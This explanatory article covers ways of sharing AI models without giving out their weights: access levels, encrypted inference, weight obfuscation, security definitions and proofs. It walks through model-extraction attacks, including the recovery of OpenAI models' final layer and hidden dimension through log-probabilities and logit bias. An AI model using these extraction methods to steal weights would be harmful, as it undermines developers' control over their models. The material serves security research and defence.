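# Sharing Access to AI Models Without Sharing the Weights: Which Protections Are Proved and Which Only Slow an Attacker

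## What it means to share a model without its weights

A large language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and an architecture, which is the instructions for doing arithmetic on them. Training sets the weights through repeated small corrections over enormous amounts of text. Anyone who has both the weights and the architecture can run the model on their own machines, train it further for purposes the developer would refuse, and give it to others. But many people outside the company have good reason to use a model or examine its internals, including hospitals with patient records, auditors checking for dangerous capabilities, academic researchers, and foreign governments deciding whether their ministries should rely on it. Cryptographers, chip makers and AI researchers have proposed several ways to give these people access without giving them the weights.

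Developers normally choose between two options, which *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes. A company can keep the model on its own servers and answer requests through an application programming interface (API), which requires users to send it their private data. Or it can publish the weights, which lets users keep their data but ends the company's control over the model. This loss of control is an example of what *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues) calls the copy problem, in which anyone who receives a piece of information gains control over its use, and usually no technical limit stops them from passing it on. A licence can forbid misuse of a downloaded model, but the file contains nothing to enforce it.

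### One layer, in numbers

A model consists of layers, and most of the work in a layer is multiplying a list of numbers by a table of weights. Here is a layer with two inputs and two outputs:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\1&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad x=\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Wx=\begin{pmatrix}2\cdot 3-1\cdot 1\\1\cdot 3+3\cdot 1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}5\\6\end{pmatrix}$$

The four entries of $W$ are weights, and they stay the same for every prompt. The 5 and the 6 are activations, the intermediate values that a model computes from an input, so they change with the input. In a real model, a simple nonlinear function then alters the activations, and another table of weights multiplies the result. *Taylor Unswift* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) describes one such block of a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, as two weight matrices with a nonlinear function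 between them. In Llama-3-8B, a fairly small open model used in the paper's experiments, the second matrix has 4,096 by 14,336 entries, or nearly 59 million weights, and the model has 32 layers.

Suppose the toy layer is the last one, and the model has only two tokens (words or pieces of words) to choose from, "yes" and "no". Then 5 and 6 are its logits, the raw scores for each possible next token. The softmax formula turns them into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total, which gives about 27% for "yes" and 73% for "no". An ordinary user sees only the word that comes out, not the scores or probabilities.

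A gradient measures how much one number changes when another number that feeds into it changes slightly. If the top left weight rises from 2 to 2.01, the first output rises from 5 to 5.03, so the gradient of that output with respect to that weight is 3. Training uses such gradients to work out which way to move each weight. The gradient of the first output with respect to the first input is 2, which is the weight itself, so in a single linear layer anyone who receives the gradient with respect to the input learns the secret weights. Real models stack many layers with nonlinear functions in between, which makes the relation much less direct, but the example helps explain why developers hesitate to return gradients to strangers.

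### Degrees of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, borrow their terms from software testing. Black-box access means sending inputs and seeing outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, such as certain activations or next-token probabilities. White-box access covers weights, activations and gradients, along with the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further). They also define "de facto white-box" access, in which an outsider can run any process on the model indirectly but cannot copy its parameters. They say this allows every test of the model itself that full white-box access allows, including gradient-based attacks, fine-tuning and study of its internal mechanisms. Most proposals for sharing a model safely with auditors are attempts to provide this kind of access.

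The term "white-box access" has no settled meaning. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) use it for full access to activations and gradients, and they class logits and fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box access. They think a company could grant even white-box access through an API while keeping the weights on its own servers. The glossary in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter definition, which requires full visibility into weights, architecture and training data. A contract or regulation that promises an auditor "white-box access" therefore leaves open the most sensitive point, which is whether the auditor can take a copy of the weights or only compute with them.

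The risk of theft tends to rise with the depth of access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) says that stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to reproduce the system from scratch, if cost is ignored. According to Charnock and colleagues, log-probabilities (the logarithms of the next-token probabilities) can reveal a model's size and parts of its architecture, and activations and gradients may help someone recover internal parameters. How much access auditors need is a separate dispute.

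Structured access is the general name for the middle ground between publishing a model and giving no one access. Shevlane set out the idea in *Structured access* (2022). The developer arranges controlled, arm's-length interactions with the system instead of releasing it, so that people can use its safe capabilities without gaining the dangerous ones. The developer has to restrict what users do with the model and stop them from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Bluemke and colleagues add that an owner who provides access through an API can withdraw it if harmful capabilities are discovered.

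### Who holds the machine

In the simplest form of structured access, the developer runs the model and everyone else sends requests. This can also work for an auditor who needs activations or gradients, if the developer runs the auditor's code and returns only the results. Hiding the weights from users then takes almost no extra effort. *SpliTEE* (2026), a design for private use of language models, lists this as one of two goals and treats it as "readily achieved" by remote hosting. But the same passage excludes attacks in which a user crafts prompts and deduces the model's parameters from the responses. That exclusion matters because every outside user receives responses, and these carry information about the model. The others who might steal the weights are intruders who break into the developer's network and the developer's own staff.

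The situation is different when an outside party hosts the model. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* distinguishes the model owner, the data owner, and a service provider, which may be a cloud company or a computing service on the customer's premises. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*, reported on 2 December that Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic were offering frontier models on customers' premises.

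Whoever operates the hardware could now steal the weights. The chip maker NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists the people with privileged access to guard against: those who control the host machine, the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical computer among several virtual ones), the storage or the network, plus data-centre and support staff. The AI company Cohere's *Security Model* states that, without special hardware protection, the infrastructure provider can read anything in the host's memory. If the customer owns the data centre, it is both user and host, so it can send any prompt it likes and, unlike a remote user, has physical possession of the chips. The hardest case is probably a foreign government running the model in its own data centre.

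In the remaining arrangement, the developer gives the user a transformed copy of the model. Wang and colleagues proposed one such scheme, TaylorMLP, which replaces some of a model's weights with the coefficients of a mathematical series. The user can run the altered model on private data without sending that data anywhere. The altered model is deliberately slow, taking roughly four to eight times as long per token, so that a serious user still has a reason to ask the developer for permission and the original weights. Anyone who obtains the file has the entire protected model and can spend as long as they like trying to recover those weights. The developer cannot log or limit their queries, or recall the file. Yang and colleagues recovered the original weights the year after Wang and colleagues judged this infeasible.

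### Four things to protect

"Protecting the model" can mean several things, and a scheme that does well on one may do nothing for the others.

The exact weights are an obvious target because someone who copies them gets the whole model, can remove its safeguards by fine-tuning, and can run it unmonitored. But an attacker could do the same with different weights. If we swap the two rows of $W$ in the toy layer, then swap the matching columns in the next layer's matrix, the weights change but the model still gives the same answers. Yang and colleagues therefore consider secrecy of the original weights too weak a requirement to be of much practical use on its own, since practical attacks need not recover them in full.

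Most commercial imitators want a model's behaviour. By collecting enough questions and answers, a competitor can train a surrogate model, which imitates the original but may share none of its weights. Encryption does little to prevent this. Bluemke and colleagues distinguish input privacy, where a party processes information it cannot read, from output privacy, where nobody can work backwards from the result to what went in. The weights are an input to the computation. Even hiding them perfectly does not limit what the answers reveal, and the legitimate user has to be able to read those answers. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) also says that preventing extraction of the model through queries needs a separate defence.

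The user also has secrets in the prompts, and usually in the responses. The hospital wants to protect these secrets, and may well want to protect them from the developer.

The last thing to protect is the integrity of the result, meaning that the answer came from the agreed model and nobody altered it on the way. Bluemke and colleagues give the example of an audited model, whose recipient may want proof that no one has modified it since the audit. Keeping the weights secret makes integrity harder to verify, because users cannot check weights they cannot see. Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs address this problem. An attestation is a statement signed by hardware about which software runs on which chip. A zero-knowledge proof, as Brundage and colleagues define it, lets one party show another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

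### Private inference usually means private prompts

Most recent papers on "private" or "secure" inference (running a trained model) protect the prompt rather than the weights. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (2026), a client encrypts a prompt and a server computes on it without being able to read it. The server holds the weights unencrypted, and the paper's threat model (its statement of who the attacker is and what they can see and do) treats them as public and explicitly leaves them unprotected. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) uses the same arrangement. Its server is semi-honest, meaning that the operator follows the protocol but tries to learn secrets from the data passing through, in this case the prompt and the generated tokens. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) also aims to hide prompts and responses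 from a cloud provider, while keeping every calculation that involves weights on that provider's hardware.

A scheme that disguises weights may do so to protect the user. In *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026), the client takes a public model, optionally fine-tunes it, scrambles the weights with a secret rotation and uploads the result to a server. The main purpose is to stop the server's operator from recovering the client's input. The base model's developer has already published its weights and doesn't need to hide them.

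Several of these designs keep the weights from the client because the server never sends them, as with an ordinary API. If the server is in the customer's data centre, that protection is gone, and the encryption would have to cover the weights themselves. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* recognises this as a distinct setting, for cases where a third party owns the model and does not agree to share it with the server. *ENSI* (2025) lists the confidentiality of the weights as a goal alongside that of the client's data, but it protects the weights from the client, and the server still holds the model. The first thing to check in any such scheme is whose machine has the weights in readable form.

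### Five families of protection

The OECD's *Sharing trustworthy AI models with privacy-enhancing technologies* recommends several of the available tools to governments but warns that they are "not silver bullets". The tools fall into five families.

- Added noise blurs the answers or other released values at random, so that each one reveals less about what produced it.
- Homomorphic encryption allows a machine to compute on encrypted data without decrypting it, at the price of heavy computation even for simple tasks.
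- Secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs, and it needs less computation than homomorphic encryption but far more messages between the parties.
- Weight obfuscation transforms the weights so that they still compute the right answer but are hard, or so the designer hopes, to turn back into the originals.
- Trusted hardware runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, a processor feature that isolates code and data from the machine's owner and operating system, although inside that environment, as the security company Irregular notes in presenting its joint paper with Anthropic, the weights are unencrypted.

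## What a security guarantee has to state

A claim that some scheme "protects the weights" means little until its designer says who is attacking, what would count as success, and why the attack should fail. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, divide a cryptographic guarantee into four components:

- a precise description of the protocol, including how it generates keys and what it checks along the way
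- a definition of the adversary, covering its goal, its ways of interacting with the system and its computing power
- explicit assumptions, for example that factoring large integers is hard
- a proof that any adversary who reaches the goal would show one of those assumptions to be false.

Ideally there is also a fifth stage, in which someone tells the practitioner exactly what the theorem says and no more.

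For model weights, a complete guarantee might read: "An attacker who has the released file and can perform at most $2^{100}$ operations has less than one chance in a billion of recovering the weights to within 1%, unless somebody finds a fast way to solve problem P." Changing any phrase changes the guarantee. Replacing "recovering the weights" with "building a model that works about as well" makes it much stronger, and a scheme that met the old version may fail the new one. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this stronger version. Its attacker gets a limited number of views of the disguised weights and a limited amount of labelled data, and wins by producing any model whose accuracy comes within a set margin of the original's. *OML*, a proposal for distributing models that run only with the owner's permission,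 treats extracting the model and forging a permission as separate attacker goals.

### What the claim rests on

An information-theoretic guarantee holds against unlimited computing power, because the attacker never sees enough to work out the secret. A computational guarantee is weaker, because the attacker may have enough information to determine the secret but would need an infeasible amount of computation to do so. It assumes that some mathematical problem is as hard as people believe. A hardware guarantee depends on the chip preventing unauthorized access to its memory and on the manufacturer keeping its signing keys safe, and no theorem can establish either. Many published schemes instead offer a report that their designers tried certain attacks and the attacks failed.

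A single scheme can combine several of these. *PrivDNN* (2026) encrypts the most important weights of a network and leaves the others readable. The encryption method gives the encrypted weights a computational guarantee. But an attacker who holds the readable weights could try to retrain the missing ones, and the only evidence of protection against this is from experiments, which found the networks "relatively resilient" when the attacker had few labelled examples. *LoREnc* (2026), a scheme for models on users' devices, aims for practical resistance to known methods of extracting weights, not formal unrecoverability. It assumes that hardware protects the keys, and it does not cover physical side channels, such as leaks through timing and power consumption.

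Other designers have been less careful. Zhou and colleagues complain that designers of schemes for disguising weights repeatedly show that "a handful of obvious inversions fail" and then declare the result secure. Those failures are evidence only about the attacks tried, with the resources used, and an attacker can choose a different method once the design is fixed. In *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, Goldreich (2006) argues that an adversary will usually try something the designer did not foresee, so a designer can justify assumptions about the adversary's computing power but not about its strategy.

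Even an "information-theoretic" guarantee may rule out only unique recovery of the weights, and not useful partial knowledge of them. In the design of *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, the client sees a product $MW$, where $W$ is a secret square matrix with $d$ rows and $M$ has only $m<d$ rows. Infinitely many matrices fit what the client sees, so no amount of computing can single out the right one. With the toy matrix from the previous section, if $M$ is the single row $(1\;\;1)$, the client sees the column sums, 3 and 2. The client can't tell whether the first column is 2 and 1 or 10 and −7, but does know that the two numbers add up to 3. The theorem requires only that $m$ be smaller than $d$, so it would still hold if the client knew 4,095 independent combinations of the 4,096 numbers in each column. The design also uses hardware attestation to limit what a client can do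 with the product.

### A perfect mask and its price

Perfect secrecy for weights is easy to achieve. Write the toy matrix modulo 10, so that only the remainder after division by 10 counts and −1 becomes 9. The developer draws a mask $R$, choosing each entry uniformly at random from 0 to 9, and gives an untrusted processor only the sum:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&9\\1&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad R=\begin{pmatrix}7&4\\8&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad \widetilde W=W+R \bmod 10=\begin{pmatrix}9&3\\9&8\end{pmatrix}$$

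The processor sees a 9 in the top left corner. A weight of 0 with a mask of 9 would produce it, and so would 1 with 8, or 2 with 7. Each of the ten possible weights goes with exactly one mask, and all ten masks were equally likely, so seeing the 9 doesn't change the odds on any weight:

$$\Pr[W_{11}=w \mid \widetilde W_{11}=9]=\Pr[W_{11}=w]$$

This holds for every entry, as long as the developer uses each mask only once. It also depends on the modulus. Zhou and colleagues describe a version that uses ordinary real numbers and a mask drawn from a bell curve. That version gives strong protection but not perfect secrecy, because a very large sum makes a large weight somewhat more likely.

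The processor multiplies $\widetilde W$ by the input $x=(3,1)$ and gets 30 and 35, or 0 and 5 modulo 10. To remove the mask's contribution, the trusted side, which holds $R$, computes $Rx$ and gets 25 and 29, or 5 and 9 modulo 10. It then subtracts modulo 10 to get 5 and 6, the correct answer. But computing $Rx$ took four multiplications, as many as computing $Wx$ directly. For the Llama-3-8B matrix with 4,096 by 14,336 entries, removing the mask and computing $Wx$ directly each take nearly 59 million multiplications per token. Zhou and colleagues call the construction "self-defeating", because it was meant to spare the trusted side this work.

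Designers therefore use structured masks. In a rank-one mask, each entry is the product of one number for its row and one for its column. For the same Llama matrix, such a mask needs only 18,432 random numbers, and removing it takes about 18,432 multiplications. However, there are far fewer possible masks than possible weight matrices, so the mask cannot hide the weights perfectly, and the claim that it hides them well enough needs other support.

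### Attackers who follow the rules and attackers who don't

A semi-honest adversary follows the protocol, while a malicious one may do anything, such as sending malformed inputs, returning false results or stopping halfway. A scheme that holds against semi-honest adversaries can fail completely against malicious ones. Koblitz and Menezes describe a zero-knowledge protocol in which one party proves to a verifier that it knows a secret. The security proof relied on an unstated assumption that the verifier had chosen certain parameters properly. Other researchers later showed that a dishonest verifier could choose bad parameters and learn the secret, and nobody knows an efficient way to check them.

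Work on models that run on a customer's own device usually assumes that the device's owner is semi-honest. Zhou and colleagues and *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) both make this assumption, although in both papers the owner controls the machine and could change what the processor returns. Both papers present attacks, and the assumption is conservative for an attack because a malicious owner can do everything a semi-honest one can. But a defence that is secure only against semi-honest owners has no guarantee against an owner who tampers with the computation, and a customer who wants to steal a frontier model has no obvious reason not to tamper.

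If several parties share the work, the guarantee must also state how many of them may collude, or pool what they have seen. Suppose the developer gives the masked matrix $\widetilde W$ to one company and the mask $R$ to another. Each company sees only uniformly random numbers and learns nothing about the weights, however powerful its computers. Together they can recover the whole model with one subtraction per weight, so the perfect secrecy depends on the two companies not combining their data. That is a legal and political matter, and two companies owned by the same government count as one party.

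### Three games for released weights

Cryptographers often define security through a game, a short procedure that the attacker either wins or loses. A scheme is secure if every attacker with a stated amount of computing power has only a negligible advantage. Yang and colleagues wrote three such games for schemes that give users a transformed model to run themselves. In all three, the developer trains weights $W$, generates a secret key $sk$ and a public key $pk$ (some schemes need neither), and publishes $W'=\text{Release}(sk,W)$. Yang and colleagues also require correctness, which means that the released model must always give the same result as the original, within a small tolerance because two runs of a neural network can differ slightly.

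The weight recovery game is the simplest:

$$W\leftarrow \text{Train}(D),\qquad W'\leftarrow \text{Release}(sk,W),\qquad W^{*}\leftarrow \mathcal A(pk,W')$$

The attacker $\mathcal A$ wins if its guess $W^{*}$ matches $W$ up to the tolerance, and its advantage is the probability of winning. Yang and colleagues think this definition is mainly useful for showing that a scheme is broken, as they did with TaylorMLP. Passing it proves little, because a scheme can pass and still give the attacker a fully working model. For example, if the developer had trained the model from scratch, a "release" that only swapped rows, as in the toy layer earlier, would pass because an attacker could not know the original order. Similarly, Goldreich points out that some texts once defined encryption as secure if nobody could find the key, a definition met by a method that ignores the key and sends the message unchanged.

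The efficient inference game fits schemes that deliberately slow the released model down. The attacker receives $pk$, $W'$ and an input $x$, and must produce the released model's answer with less computation than running that model takes. The attacker doesn't have to find the original weights, so storing $W'$ at lower precision to make the model run faster would count as an attack if the answers stayed the same. The explicit limit on computation is necessary because an attacker with more time could train a faster copy from the slow model's answers.

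In the indistinguishability game, the developer trains two models, $W_0$ and $W_1$, on the same data, making sure that their weights differ. A coin toss $b$ decides which one to release. The attacker receives both sets of original weights along with the released version, and guesses which original it came from. Its advantage is

$$2\left|\Pr[\text{correct guess}]-\tfrac12\right|$$

This is 0 for an attacker who guesses blindly, 0.5 for one who is right three times in four, and 1 for one who is always right. Yang and colleagues modelled the game on a standard definition of secure encryption, in which an attacker who knows two messages cannot tell which one a ciphertext contains.

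Yang and colleagues proved that security in either the indistinguishability game or the efficient inference game implies security against weight recovery. Both proofs show that an attacker who can recover the weights can also win the other game. In the indistinguishability game, the attacker recovers the weights from $W'$ and checks whether they match $W_0$. In the efficient inference game, the attacker recovers the weights and runs them at full speed. Yang and colleagues proved nothing about how efficient inference and indistinguishability relate.

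The efficient inference proof is limited because its game covers a single input. To win, an attacker must recover the weights and run them once using much less computation than running the released model once. An attacker who spends ten minutes recovering the weights and then answers a million prompts at full speed may lose the game, despite having defeated the slowdown for every practical purpose. A definition that averaged the computation for recovering the weights over many prompts would describe the threat better.

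### Can any usable release pass the indistinguishability test?

Probably no scheme can meet the security definition as Yang and colleagues wrote it. The attacker has both original models in readable form and can run the released one. Suppose that for some prompt $W_0$ gives "yes" a probability of 90% and $W_1$ gives it 40%. Correctness requires the released model to agree with its own original, so the attacker can run all three on that prompt and see which original the released model matches. The guess is right every time, so the advantage is 1, even if the disguise has no flaw.

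The test fails only if the two models give the same answers. The game requires only that their weights differ, and two training runs on the same data normally start from different random numbers and produce models that disagree on some prompts. The definition limits the attacker's computation, and one could set that limit too low for these three runs. But then the guarantee would cover only attackers who lack the computation to run the model they received.

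The analogy with encryption fails here because a released model has to work in the attacker's hands. A ciphertext is useless without the key, so it can look the same whatever the message. One repair is to restrict the game to pairs of models that give identical answers on every input, such as the toy model and its row-swapped twin. Some scheme might pass that version, but this would show only that the release hides which of several equivalent descriptions the developer started from.

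Goldreich describes another way to define security, which is to imagine an ideal service and require that the real system give an adversary nothing more than the ideal would. For weights, the natural ideal is a sealed machine that only answers prompts. A remote API already comes close to this. The standard is extremely demanding for a downloadable file, but it at least describes what a developer wants.

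### Reductions, and why their direction matters

Nobody can test a scheme against every possible attacker, so a computational proof relates the scheme to a problem that many people have already tried to solve. Learning with Errors (LWE) is a common choice. It starts with a secret list of $n$ numbers $s$, modulo some number $q$. Each sample consists of a uniformly random list $a$ and a single number

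$$b=\langle a,s\rangle+e \bmod q$$

where $\langle a,s\rangle$ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and $e$ is a small random error. The task is to find $s$ from many samples.

Suppose $q=17$ and the secret is $s=(4,7)$. For $a=(5,3)$ the sum is $20+21=41$, which is 7 modulo 17, and an error of $+1$ makes it 8. For $a=(2,11)$ the sum is 85, which is 0 modulo 17, and an error of −1 makes it 16. School algebra would recover the two unknowns from these two equations if there were no errors. The errors make each equation only nearly true, and combining equations in the usual way makes the errors grow until they hide the answer. An attacker could try all 289 possible secrets here, but real systems use secrets hundreds of numbers long. Cryptographers believe that LWE is hard for suitable choices of the secret and the errors, but the difficulty also depends on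 the "modulo $q$" step. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that without this step, ordinary least-squares regression finds the secret efficiently under mild conditions.

A reduction connects a scheme to such a problem. To show that breaking a scheme is at least as hard as solving LWE, the designer gives a procedure that converts any LWE puzzle into an instance of the scheme, so that anyone who breaks the instance also solves the puzzle. If LWE is hard, then no efficient attack on the scheme exists.

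The conversion has to turn LWE into the task of breaking the scheme. Rewriting the attacker's task as an LWE problem is often easier, but it shows only that someone who could solve LWE could also break the scheme. There may be a much easier attack. For example, sorting a list of numbers can be turned into a route-planning problem by placing the numbers along a road and asking for the shortest trip that visits them all. Finding the shortest route is very hard in general, but sorting is still easy. Liu and colleagues found this mistake, among others, in the security argument for ArrowCloak, a scheme for disguising weights on an untrusted processor. They also point out that a faulty argument doesn't mean the scheme is broken, since a scheme can be secure even if no one has proved it.

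A reduction in the right direction may still guarantee very little. Koblitz and Menezes call the loss between the two problems the tightness gap. If the gap is $2^{40}$, the theorem guarantees only that breaking the scheme is at least one trillionth as hard as solving the underlying problem. They calculated the guarantee for a well-known random bit generator at a size that other researchers had thought the theory supported. The best available theorem guaranteed security only against adversaries whose running time was below a huge negative number, which rules out every possible adversary.

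The choice of assumption also matters, since a designer could always "prove" a scheme secure by assuming that it is secure. Goldreich prefers simple assumptions because people can judge them more easily. Koblitz and Menezes think many papers fall short of this and rely on assumptions that do little more than restate that the adversary's task is hard. New and little-studied assumptions also have a poor record. In 2013 cryptographers proposed a tool called multilinear maps, and others quickly used it to build new schemes, including ways of making whole programs unreadable. Researchers later showed that four variants of the underlying assumption were false, and their attacks also broke several of the schemes for hiding programs.

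### Proofs and deployed systems

A correct proof applies to the system it describes, which may not be the one people use. In 2009 the cryptographer Yehuda Lindell published what he called a rigorous proof of security for the way two Bluetooth devices agree on a secret key. Nine years later, as Koblitz and Menezes recount, Biham and Neumann presented an attack that worked on all Bluetooth implementations and gave the attacker the key in a quarter of cases. The devices exchange points on a curve, each with two coordinates, and run a check to detect tampering. Lindell's proof treated each point as a single object and assumed that the check covered all of it, but the real check covered only one coordinate.

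Attacks on TLS, the encryption that protects web traffic, have repeatedly exploited details that its security proofs left out or assumed away. A 2001 proof left out padding, the filler that brings a message up to a fixed length, and an attack published in 2003 exploited it. The designers changed the protocol in 2006. A 2011 proof covered the new version on the assumption that a failed decryption does not reveal its cause, but a 2013 attack used tiny timing differences to reveal it. The 2018 version dropped the mode of encryption that these attacks exploited. A computer can confirm that each step of a proof follows from a model of the system, but somebody still has to make sure that the model matches the system. In 2019, Drucker and Gueron found an attack on a part of the 2018 version that both automated analysis and hand-written proofs had covered.

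Koblitz and Menezes conclude that "provable security" is a misleading name and prefer to speak of an argument. They first made this case in *Another look at "provable security"* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2007), posted in 2004, which drew angry replies. Goldreich called their claims "utterly wrong". He accepts that some schemes were broken after cryptographers had proved them secure, but he blames inadequate definitions rather than the proofs. He adds that schemes based on intuition have failed far more often than those with clear definitions and rigorous analysis. *The Swift-Boating of Modern Cryptography* (2007), a blog post, attacked a later article by Koblitz and collected letters of protest from other cryptographers. Damgård, in *A "proof-reading" of some issues in cryptography*, argued more mildly that theoreticians and practitioners both misunderstand what security results mean for real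 systems. *Breaking Provably Secure Systems* (2010) states that provably secure systems "can and have been broken".

The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Most of the failures that Koblitz and Menezes collected come from the definition or the model, which Goldreich also blames. Koblitz and Menezes still want proofs, which they think force designers to be precise and rule out whole classes of attack, so that testers can concentrate on the rest. Neither side's argument supports a scheme that has no proof. Yang and colleagues, who cite Koblitz and Menezes, ask designers of weight release schemes for a formal proof and for serious attempts to break the scheme before anyone relies on it.

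They have a particular reason to want both in advance. Once a developer has published a disguised model, switching to a better disguise does not protect the copies that people already have. The designers of TLS, by contrast, could respond to attacks with new versions, as they did in 2006 and 2018.

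## What permitted answers reveal, and what noise can do about it

Even if a developer could build the sealed machine described above, which answers prompts and shows nothing of its inner workings, its answers would still depend on the weights, so anyone who collected enough answers would learn something about the model. Hiding the computation better would not change this, so every way of sharing a usable model exposes at least as much as an ordinary text API. This minimum exposure is the black-box baseline. An attack on a disguised model shows a flaw in the disguise only if the attacker gets more, or needs less effort, than someone who asks questions and trains a model on the replies.

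The baseline depends on what the interface returns. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026), a paper on measuring how much training data leaks through language model APIs, describes a range of outputs from text alone to the logits of every token in the vocabulary. Common APIs return the probabilities of at most 20 tokens. The replies can also reveal secrets other than the weights. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, 2025) includes training data and prompts among the targets of extraction attacks.

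### Exact copies and imitations

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two goals an attacker who can only send queries may have, accuracy and fidelity. An attacker who wants accuracy needs a model that does as well as the original on some kind of task. Fidelity requires a copy that gives the same answer as the original on every input, including the ones the original gets wrong. A copy of a medical model might pass the same exam as the original but lack fidelity because it gets different questions wrong.

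A user can recover the exact weights of a very simple model with only a few queries. If a user sends the toy layer the input (1, 0), it returns 2 and 1, which is the first column of $W$, and (0, 1) returns the second column. According to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026), Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2016 that a moderate number of API queries was enough to copy linear models, decision trees and shallow neural networks with high fidelity. Later attacks worked on deeper networks, but only those that use ReLU, a nonlinear function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Carlini and colleagues explain why these methods don't work on commercial language models. Such models take words as inputs, so an attacker can't change an input very slightly and measure how the output changes. They also contain components that the attacks can't handle, return numbers of limited precision, and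 are orders of magnitude larger.

### One layer of OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues therefore went after a single layer, the last one, which turns the model's final activations into logits. It has a weakness that comes from its shape. Suppose the toy model has a third token, "maybe", so that its last layer has three rows:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\1&3\\3&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}5\\6\\11\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\1&3\\3&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\7\\7\end{pmatrix}$$

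Both times the third logit is the sum of the other two. The same will happen for every prompt, because the third row of weights is the sum of the other two rows. Someone who sees only the logits can work out that the three scores come from two underlying numbers. This tells them how the rows of weights are related. It also tells them the model's hidden dimension, which is the number of activations that enter the last layer. In real models, the number of logits exceeds the hidden dimension by much more. GPT-4 had a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, with one logit for each, and hidden dimensions are usually in the thousands.

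No commercial API that the team knew of returned all the logits. But OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the top five tokens and let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, a feature called logit bias. Together these features exposed the complete list. With OpenAI's permission, the team tested five of its models as they stood on 1 January 2024:

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it (US dollars) | Cost of the whole last layer (US dollars) |
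|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | 1 | 4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | 2 | 12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 2 | 12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | 200 | 2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | 800 | 8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were correct. The team recovered the last layer's weights only for ada and babbage, with a typical error below 0.0007 per weight, and then deleted the data. For comparison, on open models, where the team could check everything, guessing the weights at random gave an error of about 0.02.

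The recovered layer is not quite the original, because many different matrices would produce the same logits if the rest of the model changed to match, and an attacker can't tell them apart with any number of queries. The layer is also a small part of a large model. In LLaMA-65B, an open model with a vocabulary of 32,000 and a hidden dimension of 8,192, it would hold about 262 million of 65 billion weights, or 0.4%. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond one layer and no immediate practical use for the layer itself. Still, their attack was the first to extract precise information about the weights of a deployed transformer.

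OpenAI had asked the team not to publish the size of the gpt-3.5-turbo models. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta had found the same weakness independently. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), released the same month, they estimated gpt-3.5-turbo's size at about 4,096, for less than 1,000 dollars.

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of the security of hosted models, describes the changes as restrictions on log-probabilities and logit bias, the two features the attacks relied on. Removing only the log-probabilities would not have been enough, because Carlini and colleagues could still use logit bias alone to recover each logit to about 18 bits of precision, although this took roughly 15 times as many queries as their best method. They also tested a decoy that adds meaningless dimensions to the last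 layer. It made GPT-2 Small, which has a hidden dimension of 768, appear to have a hidden dimension of 1,024.

Theoretical work since then has focused on how much of the probability list an attacker needs. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that an efficient algorithm can extract a model if it sees the full list of probabilities for each answer and the model's logits have the low-dimensional structure shown above. APIs that return only the top 5 or 20 tokens don't provide that full list. The 2026 paper works out exactly what remains hidden at each position in the text. If an API returns true probabilities and the top five add up to 97%, the attacker is unsure only about how the last 3% divides among the other tokens. A surrogate whose probabilities are closer to the original's is not necessarily more capable,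 so the paper measures capability separately.

### From text to gradients

An interface that returns numbers can leak far more information than one that returns words. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. The logits behind it depend on thousands of separate numbers, and 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each can carry up to about 65,000 bits, several thousand times as much. Most of this information is about the prompt rather than the weights.

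*What do your logits know?* (2026) gives some idea of how much of that capacity models use. Its experiments trained small classifiers to recover features of an input that the model had not been asked about. A few dozen of the highest final logits contained about as much of this information as the top two logits at every layer. Classifiers given only the top 20 final logits, which an ordinary API might return, still beat chance, in some cases after training on only 100 examples.

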